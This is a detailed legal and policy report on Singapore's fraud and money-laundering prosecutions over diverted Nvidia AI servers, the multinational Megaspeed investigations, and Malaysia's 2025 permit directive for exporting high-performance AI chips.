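| Aaron Woon | Head of sales at Aperia | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer of Aperia | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Li Ming | Alleged controller of Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud, and 3 for fraudulent trading, misuse of a bank account and abetting a director's lack of diligence |
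| Aperia International | Server buyer | 5 of fraud |
| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | Server buyer | 2 of fraud |
| A-Speed Infotech | Server buyer in the Aperia group | 1 of fraud |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Server buyer | 2 of fraud |
| Shi Bingzhe | Officer of Superphi and NJ Global Financial | 41 of money laundering |
| Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Bought servers from Aperia International | Money laundering |

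### Why prosecutors charged fraud

The main charges are under section 424B of the Penal Code, which covers fraud connected with contracts for goods or services. No defendant is charged with breaking a US export rule, because that is not an offence in Singapore. An American supplier asks who will use its servers because the answer can determine whether it may lawfully sell them. Prosecutors allege that the defendants gave false answers, which would be a crime against the supplier wherever the servers went. The Edge Singapore reported in July 2026 that prosecutors had not accused Dell, Super Micro, Asus or Nvidia of wrongdoing.

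This approach fits the policy ministers set out in February 2025, under which Singapore enforces multilateral export controls but not those that other countries impose unilaterally. In April 2026 an MP asked Shanmugam about the Super Micro indictment in New York. He replied that Singapore "will only investigate and enforce breaches of our own laws", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026). He added that the United States had not shared information about any Singapore companies or people involved in that case.

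The government expects companies to take foreign controls into account, though this is not a legal duty. Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*, a law firm's note to businesses, warned that ignoring this expectation could damage their reputations. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the government said it did not condone companies circumventing other countries' controls "through fraud or dishonest practices".

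The practical argument for this policy is that Singapore hosts American and Chinese companies, and enforcing Washington's unilateral rules would make it harder to refuse the same request from Beijing. The drawback is that Singapore can act against diversion only when someone breaks a domestic law in the process.

The Strategic Goods (Control) Act, Singapore's own export control law, requires a permit to export, tranship or carry in transit the military and dual-use goods on a national list. It also covers brokering and transfers of technology. The list follows those of the multilateral export control regimes. A catch-all control extends the Act to unlisted goods when the exporter knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will use them for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for missiles that can carry them.

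The Act is poorly suited to this case. The United States set its AI chip thresholds outside the multilateral regimes, so Singapore's list does not include them. The multilateral lists cover very fast computers, but the speed test is based on 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need for simulations. AI mostly uses arithmetic of 16 bits or fewer, which counts towards the US measure, TPP. Some AI servers may therefore need a Singapore permit while others that the United States controls do not. Police have not announced any charge under the Act. The catch-all control would also be hard to use, because training a commercial chatbot is not part of a weapons programme.

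### What prosecutors must prove

To convict someone of fraud, prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted dishonestly or fraudulently and either made a false statement to the supplier or conspired with someone who did. They do not have to prove that a server contained a controlled chip or reached China, but evidence of either would help them show a motive to lie.

The two sides will probably dispute when Aperia decided to sell the servers. A company that ordered servers for its own use and later decided to sell them did not necessarily lie when it ordered them. But the alleged sales to Superphi and NJ Global Financial continued for about ten months, which makes a later change of plan harder to believe. If Aperia still named itself as the end user after it began selling to them, prosecutors would have a strong argument that it knew the statements were false.

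The term "end user" can also be ambiguous for a cloud company, which owns servers and rents them to others. A defendant could say it understood the term to mean the servers' owner. That defence might work if the company rented out the servers, but not if it sold them.

Super Micro is an alleged victim in the Singapore case, while prosecutors in New York accuse its co-founder, Wally Liaw, of helping to deceive its compliance staff in a separate scheme. Liaw denies the accusation. Nobody has publicly alleged that Super Micro employees knew the truth about the orders in the Singapore case. If defence lawyers found evidence that some did, they could argue that the company was not deceived. Prosecutors could reply that the defendants still lied to the staff responsible for checking the sale.

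The money-laundering charges depend on the fraud allegations, because prosecutors must show that the servers or the money came from a crime. Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia International's fraud. That is easier to prove than actual knowledge, but prosecutors will still need to show what he had seen or been told about how Aperia got the servers.

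### The defendants' position

Wei pleaded not guilty, Hess (2026) reported on 7 July in *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*. The court had just raised his bail to S$1.25 million, according to CNA's *Tech firm CEO charged with laundering S$38 million in bungalow purchase* (2026). His lawyers, from WongPartnership, said he and the three Aperia companies would contest every charge.

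*Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) also quotes the lawyers' first indication of their defence. They asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account, and said the transactions involved suppliers and customers in the United States and elsewhere and had to comply with several countries' rules. US rules did change during this period. BIS extended its controls on Chinese-owned companies a month before the first alleged offences and published the AI Diffusion Rule a month before the last. These changes could help Wei if the dispute is about what he understood a supplier's form to mean, but would not help much if prosecutors prove that he knowingly named a false end user.

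The other three original defendants had not said how they would plead by 6 July, according to *英伟达AI芯片欺诈案升级 新加坡主嫌新增洗钱指控* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The case against Shi began only in November.

### The unknown destination and the DeepSeek link

The police have not publicly established where the servers ended up. In March 2025 Shanmugam could trace them only as far as Malaysia. He said there was some basis for assuming they had gone elsewhere, but he did not want to speculate. Malaysia opened its own inquiry into the same servers. The charges against Shi add two more buyers to the chain, but police have not said where those buyers sent or kept the 917 machines. Hess says the servers were rerouted to China, a claim the police did not make when they announced the charges.

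The reported connection to DeepSeek is even weaker. A few weeks before the arrests, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was the focus of the US investigation into intermediaries in Singapore. The broadcaster CNA and other local media then linked the arrests to shipments of Nvidia chips to China, according to The Edge Singapore. Many later reports presented the two stories together, which makes the connection look stronger than it is.

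When a reporter asked Shanmugam whether any of the chips had reached China, and DeepSeek in particular, he answered only that the servers had gone to Malaysia. He also called the case "unrelated" to speculation about circumventing US controls. He seems to have meant that Singapore had started the investigation independently, since he then said the servers might contain controlled items.

The alleged false statements began about 14 months before DeepSeek launched its assistant in January 2025, so some of the servers could have reached DeepSeek in time to be useful. The dates don't establish that they did, and the servers could equally have gone to any other company. Police have not mentioned DeepSeek in announcing the charges.

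### What fraud charges can deter

Fraud law has an advantage over port controls in Singapore because it applies to false statements rather than the movement of goods. Most Nvidia products billed to Singapore are delivered elsewhere, so its customs officers never see them. A buyer who lies to a supplier from a Singapore office could still be guilty of fraud, even if the servers go straight from Taiwan to Johor.

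Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as a wilful breach of US export control law. Each money-laundering charge against an individual carries up to 10 years. A company convicted of laundering can be fined S$1 million or twice the value of the criminal benefits, whichever is higher, according to Boult. The second amount could ruin a company that bought tens of millions of dollars' worth of servers.

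The laundering charges against Shi could have the widest effect. A company that buys from a reseller never has to tell Dell or Super Micro anything, so a fraud charge alone might not cover it. If Shi is convicted of laundering, anyone in Singapore who buys AI servers second-hand, or from a distributor with an implausible amount of stock, will have a reason to ask how the seller obtained them.

Fraud prosecutions like these work only if the supplier asks the right questions and someone lies in reply. They would do little about a supplier that avoids asking, or about a Singapore company that truthfully says it will keep its servers and then rents them to customers in China. The US licence requirement of November 2026 may help with the first problem, because applicants have to declare more about who will use the chips, which gives Singapore's prosecutors more statements to check.

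Prosecutors also depend on evidence from abroad, which can be hard to obtain. The supplier's emails, order forms and compliance records may be in the United States, and records of the servers' later movements may be in Malaysia. *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) reports that in the related inquiry into Megaspeed, Singapore's authorities found insufficient evidence that Huang, a former director of the company, had made inaccurate declarations about server purchases, and cited the limited information they had received. They had asked for information about Super Micro in 2025. US officials who want Singapore to do more about diversion could help directly by answering such requests.

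Prosecution is also slow. The first charges came 15 months after the first alleged false statements, and the cases were still pending 21 months after that. Meanwhile, Nvidia's customers moved from Hopper chips to Blackwell. Any conviction would come long after anyone could recover the servers at their full value.

The threat of prosecution is probably most effective against executives with homes, bank accounts and careers in Singapore. Deterring them could still hinder smugglers, who need established companies to place large orders without arousing suspicion. The threat matters less to an organiser in China, who can look for another company in Malaysia or Thailand.

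The little evidence on deterrence so far is discouraging. In the New York case, servers worth at least US$510 million allegedly went to China about two months after the Singapore raids. The buyer, Company-1, may not have been in Singapore, and its managers may have thought that Singapore's police could not reach them. But if the allegation is true, the people behind those shipments carried on even though the raids had made headlines across the region.

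## The Megaspeed investigations

In February 2025, the month of the raids in the server fraud case, Singapore's authorities also began investigating Megaspeed International, a much larger buyer of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that installs servers in rented data centres and sells their computing power to other companies. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) cites a Bloomberg finding that the company's affiliates imported at least US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. That is about twelve times the amount prosecutors first gave for the fraud case.

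Authorities in Singapore, Malaysia and the United States have looked into whether Chinese companies obtained those chips, or access to them, in breach of US controls. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and at the start of December 2026 none of the three countries had announced charges against it.

Press reports often treat legally different accusations as the same. Sending a server from Malaysia to Shanghai without a US licence breaches US export law. Renting a Shanghai company remote access to the same server in Malaysia was generally lawful until 19 November 2026. Giving the supplier false information about who will use the server can be fraud even if the server never moves.

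### From games to chips

Megaspeed started in September 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese games business. In March 2023 it took its present name, and Huang Le Limited became its owner. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman also known as Huang Le, was Megaspeed's managing director from that month until November 2023. A new Singapore company, Swiftdata, then became the sole owner. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, is the only director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata.

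The change of owner came a month after BIS extended its licence requirement to companies anywhere in the world with a Chinese parent. There is no published evidence that the rule prompted the change. Ownership matters because if Megaspeed had a Chinese parent, it would have needed US licences for its advanced chips from the start.

It is also unclear how long Alice Huang ran the company. She stopped being a director in 2023, but the US government says she was chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left on 30 August that year. The company did not answer Liang's questions about her role.

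Megaspeed calls itself an Nvidia Cloud Partner, and Bloomberg described it as the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-east Asia. It had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). The most important to this case, Speedmatrix in Malaysia, ordered much of the hardware.

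### What Speedmatrix ordered

Reuters reviewed 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) puts their total value at US$13.3 billion. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), the records include deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, so the total does not show how much Megaspeed bought.

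The individual orders are more useful, and the table lists the largest ones that Speedmatrix recorded with Aivres Systems, a server maker in California. The chip counts are estimates based on eight chips per server and 72 per rack of GB300s, a later Blackwell model. The records list the GB300 units as "modules", but their price of more than US$3 million each fits a complete rack.

| Order | Recorded value | Approximate number of chips |
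|---|---|---|
| 249 GB300 racks, with additional components | US$940 million | 17,900 |
| 2,362 H100 servers | US$578 million | 18,900 |
| 2,248 H200 servers | US$547 million | 18,000 |
| 1,088 H100 servers | US$265 million | 8,700 |
| 818 H200 servers | US$199 million | 6,500 |
| Total | US$2.5 billion | 70,000 |

This is about US$36,000 a chip, including its share of the server. Bloomberg's figures of US$4.6 billion and at least 136,000 imported chips give about US$34,000. The two news agencies seem to have used different records, so the similar prices make both sets of figures more credible. However, Reuters could not establish which orders Aivres fulfilled or whether anyone had obtained the US licences that some of the orders may have needed.

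Aivres has ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States put on its Entity List in 2023. Nvidia told Reuters that it was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it.

In a smaller order, Megaspeed's Singapore company agreed to pay US$42 million for 166 units of the H800, which is odd because a buyer outside China could usually get the faster H100. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a supplier selling off stock after BIS restricted the H800 in October 2023.

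Most of the data-centre space in the records is in Malaysia. In May 2025 Megaspeed recorded a seven-year agreement with YTL DC South for 96 megawatts, at US$897 million. Three months later it recorded a proposal for another 100 megawatts from Computility Technology, for delivery in 2026. Megaspeed also had smaller leases with Bridge Data Centres, GDS and Brightray Science, and projects in Thailand and Indonesia.

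The YTL space could power about 69,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts a chip. This is some evidence in Megaspeed's favour, because a company that meant to send all its servers to China would have had little reason to commit to that much space or to the US$300 million bank guarantee that YTL required. But Megaspeed could still have sent some of its servers there.

### Alibaba as customer and financier

The largest customer in the records is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba. In June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged equipment to Apex as security for its obligations, and Cheong and Liang found that the pledge was still active in November 2026.

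Culper Research, an American short-seller, had drawn attention to this link in May, alleging that Alibaba may have channelled billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. Culper stood to gain from a fall in Nvidia's share price, so its claims warrant caution, but later reporting supports much of what it said about the money. Reuters found that Apex had paid about US$4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and several other suppliers of computing power in the region.

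The sums in the records also suggest that Speedmatrix bought hardware to order for Apex:

- In March 2025 Megaspeed recorded US$2.12 billion from Apex for 615 systems and US$1.52 billion for 440. The Straits Times describes both sums as refundable deposits, while AsiaOne calls the smaller one an order. Both come to about US$3.45 million a system. If each system was a rack, Apex was putting up around nine-tenths of the US$3.8 million that Speedmatrix later agreed to pay for a GB300 rack and its components.
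- A US$445 million agreement covers 2,248 computing modules, exactly the number of H200 servers that Speedmatrix ordered from Aivres.
- A US$1.1 billion supplement adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). Nvidia rates a GB300 rack at 180 petaflops for 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, and 249 racks at 180 petaflops come to exactly 44,820.

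None of this shows that a server left Malaysia. The terms look like rental, since the agreement behind the two March 2025 payments ran until March 2028 and other entries describe monthly fees of around US$14 million to US$16 million for computing services. AsiaOne notes that the documents do not identify the final users of the computing power or show any hardware reaching China.

Because Apex has a Chinese parent, sellers needed a US licence to supply it with advanced chips, even in Singapore. Apex did not need a licence to rent computing power, provided that the chips really belonged to Speedmatrix. But BIS's 2023 rule also covers sales where the purchaser is a Chinese-owned company. Prosecutors could argue that a customer who pays most of a rack's price in advance is in effect buying it. Megaspeed could reply that the deposit was refundable and that Speedmatrix owned and kept the machines.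 No court has ruled on this.

Since 19 November the Bureau of Industry and Security has required a licence for shipments to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule covers future shipments and does not make earlier rentals unlawful.

### Evidence that chips reached China

The main quantitative evidence for physical diversion is still the gap of about 50,000 chips between Bloomberg's count of Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's count of the company's equipment. The gap could include chips in storage or transit, as well as some at sites that Nvidia did not visit.

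In November 2026 Bloomberg also found Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang (The Business Times, *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). In loan documents, a Shanghai company called Shuoyao offered a GB300 rack, identified by its serial number, as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (US$14 million). A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a server with GB200 chips in documents for a loan of 90 million yuan in late 2025 (Сизов, *Технологія Nvidia Blackwell, що використовується на китайському майданчику, пов'язана з Еліс Хуан*, 2026, a Ukrainian version of the Bloomberg report).

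Shuoyao's serial number is better evidence than Kezhan's description, because a borrower has a motive to exaggerate what it owns. A GB300 rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, so the serial number also weakens Jensen Huang's argument that Blackwell systems are too heavy to smuggle.

The link to Megaspeed is weaker. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced the rack to the server maker Gigabyte. The large GB300 order in Megaspeed's records went to a different company, Aivres. Shuoyao says its ties to Megaspeed are "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". The discovery is good evidence that someone diverted a rack of 72 chips to a site connected to Alice Huang, but it does not explain what happened to the other chips in the gap or establish that Speedmatrix ever owned the rack.

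### Megaspeed's reply

Megaspeed answered the accusations on 12 November 2026. It said it had cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The law firm would also check the company's compliance with export controls. Megaspeed welcomed "appropriate scrutiny", The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports.

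A census could settle the question of the missing 50,000 chips if the law firm published serial numbers and locations that Nvidia could compare with its own records. A total alone would be less convincing, since Megaspeed is paying for the work. Reporters could not get into Megaspeed's registered office, and they found an interior design firm at Swiftdata's. Liang describes Tan's whereabouts as unclear.

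Alibaba also denies the accusations, saying that Apex has never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

### Singapore's inquiry

Singapore's police questioned Alice Huang in 2025 and withheld her passport while they investigated. They found too little evidence of false declarations to prosecute her, and the government cited the limited information it had received from the United States. Singapore has since barred her from returning because she gave the police inaccurate information.

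The police concentrated on false declarations because they had few other grounds to act under Singapore law. Renting computing power to a Chinese company is not a crime in Singapore, and a shipment from Malaysia to China would have taken place outside its territory. As in the server fraud case, the police depended on suppliers' records from abroad.

Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said on 24 November that the police had released Alice Huang because there was "no basis for further prosecution", but that the authorities were still examining whether Megaspeed had broken Singapore law and were talking to the United States (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026)). Huang's absence may make the examination harder. Reuters could not find her for comment, and because of the entry ban she cannot simply return to Singapore for another interview.

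### Malaysia's inquiry

Malaysia's position changed within a few days, at least in tone. On 10 November a minister said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation. The Star's *Miti says it has never cleared Megaspeed or subsidiary Speedmatrix* (2026) reports that MITI said on 13 November that it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reports that MITI was working with customs to find out whether anyone had re-exported chips that Speedmatrix brought into the country.

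The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because the absence of an investigation does not mean that anyone has checked the company's conduct. But the first statement described the situation poorly by the end of the week. Malaysian police had also been conducting a general inquiry into chip diversion since April 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026).

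MITI is investigating a narrower question than the Americans are. Speedmatrix needed no permit to bring chips into the data centres it rents, but it needed the government's approval to send them abroad (Loupia, 2026, *La Malaisie cherche à savoir si des puces NVIDIA ont été réexportées*). That requirement dates from July 2025. If Speedmatrix exported H100s before then with accurate papers, it may have broken US law without needing a Malaysian permit.

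### The American investigation

US officials began investigating Megaspeed before Singapore or Malaysia did. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of sales to the company in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singapore officers inspected the company in person and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. This account comes from a statement the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) issued on 16 November.

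Megaspeed became a political issue in Washington, and the two departments cited public attention as a reason for describing an open investigation.

On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, Apex and three other affiliates to the Entity List. They now need a licence for anything subject to US export rules, and BIS will review applications under a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that this is not a finding that diversion occurred.

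The charges of 8 December in the Super Micro case also involve Megaspeed. They allege that orders meant for Megaspeed involved a false customer, which would not by itself show that those servers went to China.

Congress is examining the conduct of both the government and the companies. Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged the Commerce Department's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Nvidia says it is cooperating with congressional investigations and has responded to document requests. These inquiries were still open in December.

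### Who held which evidence

The evidence in this case is spread across at least four countries. American companies know what buyers told them and which machines they sold. Singapore has the company registers, and its authorities could reach Alice Huang in 2025. Malaysia has the customs records and most of the data centres. The loan documents that identified the Shanghai rack are in China.

The June 2025 inspection shows that American and Singaporean officers could work together. But if they visited only Megaspeed's premises in Singapore, they would not have seen most of its servers, which should have been in Malaysia. The American statement does not mention any inspection in Malaysia.

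Singapore's complaint about limited information looks stronger after the December charges. Its police had asked about Super Micro in 2025, and American prosecutors now allege that a front company hid Megaspeed's role in orders for Super Micro servers. It is not known when the prosecutors found the evidence, or whether it would have supported a case against Alice Huang. But it concerned the sort of false declaration that Singapore could prosecute, so it might have helped the police if the Americans already had it in 2025.

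American officials might have held back evidence because sharing it can expose a criminal investigation, and because secrecy rules restrict the use of material that prosecutors gather through a grand jury. When the US requests legal assistance from Singapore, Singapore generally requires that the conduct would also be a crime there. A request about fraud would meet that test more easily than one about a breach of US export rules alone.

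The United States also waited 17 months after the inspection to put Megaspeed on the public Entity List. Nvidia's "no sell" list was no substitute because it did not bind other suppliers. According to Megaspeed's records, Speedmatrix ordered the 249 GB300 racks from Aivres in July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling to the group, and the Computility proposal dates from August. Secrecy may have protected the investigation, but US agents had already visited Megaspeed, so the company knew they were interested in it.

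The public listing had a quick effect. On 3 December 2026, ten days after the listing, Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reported that the data-centre operator DayOne had ended its relationship with Speedmatrix. The listing does not by itself require a landlord to remove servers a tenant already owns, but BIS treats any dealing with a listed company as a red flag.

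Serial numbers would be the most useful thing for the three governments to share now. Nvidia and the server makers could list the machines they sold for Megaspeed's use, and Malaysian officers could look for them in the data centres. The officers would need to switch the machines on as well as read the labels, given the dummy servers alleged in the New York case.

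## Malaysia's permit requirement for US AI chips

MITI's inquiry into Speedmatrix depends on a rule that the ministry introduced on 14 July 2025, which requires a Strategic Trade Permit for all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance US-origin AI chips (*Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin*, 2025). The ministry said this would "close regulatory gaps" while it reviewed whether to add the chips to Malaysia's permanent control list.

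MITI's announcement went further than the law it relied on, a section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010 that concerns weapons of mass destruction. Most diverted AI chips probably have nothing to do with such weapons, so how much the rule helps against diversion depends on whether exporters who don't suspect that use still have to ask for permission.

### The catch-all control

The Act controls trade in arms and in goods that could help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the missiles to carry them. The minister names the controlled goods in the Strategic Items List. Anyone who exports a listed item needs a permit, whatever the buyer wants it for.

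Section 12 requires exporters of goods that are not on the list to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if they know or have reason to believe that someone may use the goods for a "restricted activity". Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010), the original text of the Act, defines this as any activity that supports weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or taking part in transactions with people engaged in such activities.

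The Strategic Trade Controller, the official who administers the Act, can issue directives about particular unlisted goods. The Controller issued one for ball bearings in December 2024 and then one for AI chips, MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025).

### Which chips the directive covers

MITI took its thresholds from American rules. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the main category in the directive, 3U090, mirrors the US control-list entry 3A090. Both use TPP and "performance density", which is TPP per square millimetre, counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. The directive covers a chip that meets any one of these tests:

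- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92
- a TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92

The H100 easily meets the first test with a TPP of 15,832, and the older A100 only just meets it at about 4,990. Nvidia's H20 meets none of the four. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368, and its silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, for a density of 2.9. The Malaysian directive therefore does not cover the H20, although the United States had begun requiring a licence to sell it to China three months earlier.

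Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. Some gaming hardware exceeds that limit, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which has a TPP of about 5,300.

The directive also covers computers, circuit boards and other components that contain a qualifying chip, so an exporter cannot avoid it by installing the chip in a server.

MITI's announcement referred to chips "of US origin", but the directive has no such limit, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) points out. With that limit, an exporter could have argued that processors made in Taiwan were Taiwanese goods and therefore exempt.

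### Which movements count

Exporting means taking goods out of Malaysia by land, sea or air, or causing someone else to do so. Sending servers by lorry from Johor to Singapore is therefore an export. Transshipment means moving goods from one vessel, aircraft or vehicle to another (or back onto the same one) on their way through Malaysia, under transport documents that cover the whole journey. Transit is broader and includes goods that never leave the aircraft or ship.

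The table applies these definitions, and the limits of the directive, to some common cases.

| Event | Does the directive apply? |
|---|---|
| A Johor data centre imports servers from Taiwan | No |
| It sells them to another company in Malaysia | No |
| It rents them over a network to a customer abroad | No |
| It sends them by road to Singapore | Yes, as an export |
| A port unloads a container of servers and puts it on a ship to China | Yes, as transshipment |
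| An aircraft carrying chips lands in Kuala Lumpur and flies on | Yes, as transit |
| A foreign ship carrying chips exercises its right of passage through Malaysian waters | No |

The same rules apply in Malaysia's free industrial and commercial zones, where many electronics factories and warehouses operate.

The duty falls on anyone who intends to carry out one of these movements. MITI addressed the directive to exporters, intermediary companies and freight forwarders. In its *Announcements* (2025), MITI invited logistics companies to a workshop run with the US State Department and told them that the directive "introduces a legal liability" for freight forwarders. The Act also applies outside Malaysia, to people of any nationality. A director in Singapore who arranges an unlawful export from Johor could face charges in Malaysia, though Malaysia would first have to obtain custody of the director.

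### Notice, permits and penalties

The procedure is in MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*. The exporter emails an assessment form to the ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before the shipment. On the form, the exporter gives the model and number of chips, the end user, the final destination and the intended use, and states whether the end user is a military body or under sanctions. The secretariat then tells the exporter by email whether the shipment needs a permit.

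If it does, the exporter must apply with a statement of end use, the manufacturer's export-control classification and a reexport licence from the country of origin. MITI can attach conditions to a permit or refuse it. The exporter must give at least 30 days' notice, but MITI set no deadline for its own reply in the directive or the guideline.

Checks continue after delivery. According to MITI's *Invitation to STA 2010 Client’s Day and STA 2010 Clinic (Southern Region)*, the holder of a single-use permit must submit a delivery verification statement within two months of the export. Permit holders must keep their documents for at least six years. Since December 2025, companies whose internal compliance programme has MITI's approval have been able to apply for permits that cover many shipments. These companies keep the verification statements and submit them only on request. This is convenient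 for an electronics factory with regular customers, but it gives MITI less information about each delivery.

An individual who knowingly fails to notify MITI when section 12 requires it faces up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both. A company faces a fine of up to RM20 million. These maximums are halved for anyone who did not act knowingly. The 2010 bill set these amounts as minimum penalties.

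The RM20 million fine is about US$4.8 million, the price of roughly 20 of the H100 servers in Megaspeed's records. For a company shipping hundreds of servers, the fine alone would be a modest cost. Prison for its managers would be a stronger deterrent, and so would losing the servers, which officers can seize.

### Does an exporter without suspicion have to notify?

Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that "all" exports of US AI chips were subject to a permit. But in the same paragraph it said that section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010 applies to someone who knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect misuse or a restricted activity.

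The directive contains the same tension. Its third paragraph requires notice only if the exporter knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that the chips are for a restricted activity. Its fifth paragraph does not mention suspicion and requires "any person" who intends to export the chips to apply for a permit after the authorities have decided whether to allow the shipment. The two could be reconciled by reading the fifth paragraph as describing what happens after a notice under the third.

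The law firms mostly start from the narrower reading. Rahmat Lim & Partners concluded that, on the plain wording, exporters don't have to give notice if they neither know nor have reason to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction, but added that MITI might require it anyway. Baker McKenzie also thought the requirement applies only if weapons of mass destruction may be involved, and was unsure how closely MITI would examine ordinary commercial exports, including those to Chinese technology companies. Donovan & Ho described both the announcement and the directive's suspicion test but did not resolve the difference between them.

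The ball-bearing directive supports the narrow reading. It uses almost identical wording about knowledge and suspicion. Ball bearings are used in many ordinary products, including bicycles and washing machines, so MITI can hardly have meant every exporter of them to give 30 days' notice.

For AI chips, however, MITI's guideline goes further. It tells companies to complete the form if their product meets the technical specification or if they cannot tell whether it does, and suspicion is not a condition at that stage. Its warning signs, such as shell companies, unclear onward destinations and more chips than a data centre seems to need, also concern ordinary diversion. In July 2026 Malaysia described the measure to the World Trade Organization as licensing for the export of unlisted AI chips, according to the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026). Malaysia cited a United Nations resolution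 on weapons of mass destruction as one of its reasons.

MITI could try to close the gap with another part of section 12. In Malaysia's 2010 bill, the duty to notify also arises when the authorities have informed someone that an item "will or may be used" for a restricted activity. MITI could argue that the directive informed every exporter by describing AI chips as items that may be used in that way. But the directive bases the duty to notify on knowledge and suspicion, so a defendant could reply that MITI did not rely on this part of section 12.

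The definition of a restricted activity also gives MITI some additional scope, because it includes transactions with people engaged in weapons work. A seller might therefore have a duty to notify if it knew that its Chinese customer also worked on nuclear missiles, even if the chips were for something else. The definition is much harder to apply when the customer is a start-up training a chatbot.

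An exporter with no suspicion should first check whether its product is on the Strategic Items List, which includes some high-performance computers and encryption equipment. If the product is listed, the exporter needs a permit regardless of the directive. If not, the exporter probably has no duty to notify under section 12, but under MITI's guideline it should still send the form.

Sending the form is safer. It means some paperwork and a delay of at least a month, but an exporter that decides for itself that nothing is suspicious may have to defend that judgement in court, and even an unintentional breach is an offence.

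The uncertainty matters more for a prosecution. Someone who secretly sends servers to a commercial AI company in Shenzhen could argue that section 12 did not apply, because nobody had reason to suspect a weapons programme. Prosecutors might have a better case under customs law if the exporter described the servers falsely. A court could have to decide the question in a case over the AI servers that Malaysian officers seized in October 2026.

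### A server resold after a year

Suppose a Malaysian company buys an eight-chip H100 server from Taiwan in August 2025 and installs it in a data centre in Johor. The company needs no MITI permit to import the server and does not have to register it. A year later, the company wants newer chips and agrees to sell the server to a cloud company in Indonesia with no Chinese parent.

Each chip is above the TPP threshold, so the directive covers the whole server. The Malaysian company is the exporter even if it hires a freight forwarder, because it causes the server to leave the country. The freight forwarder may also be liable.

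The seller has no reason to suspect a link to weapons, so it could ship at once on the narrow reading of section 12. If it follows the guideline and wants to ship on 15 September 2026, it must send the form by 16 August, naming the Indonesian buyer and describing the intended use. The secretariat then decides whether the sale needs a permit.

The request for a reexport licence could cause confusion, because in August 2026 an ordinary Indonesian buyer did not need a US licence and the seller would have none to attach. The directive does not address this case, but the guideline's checklist lists the US licence only as "if applicable". The seller would benefit from explaining in writing why it does not apply.

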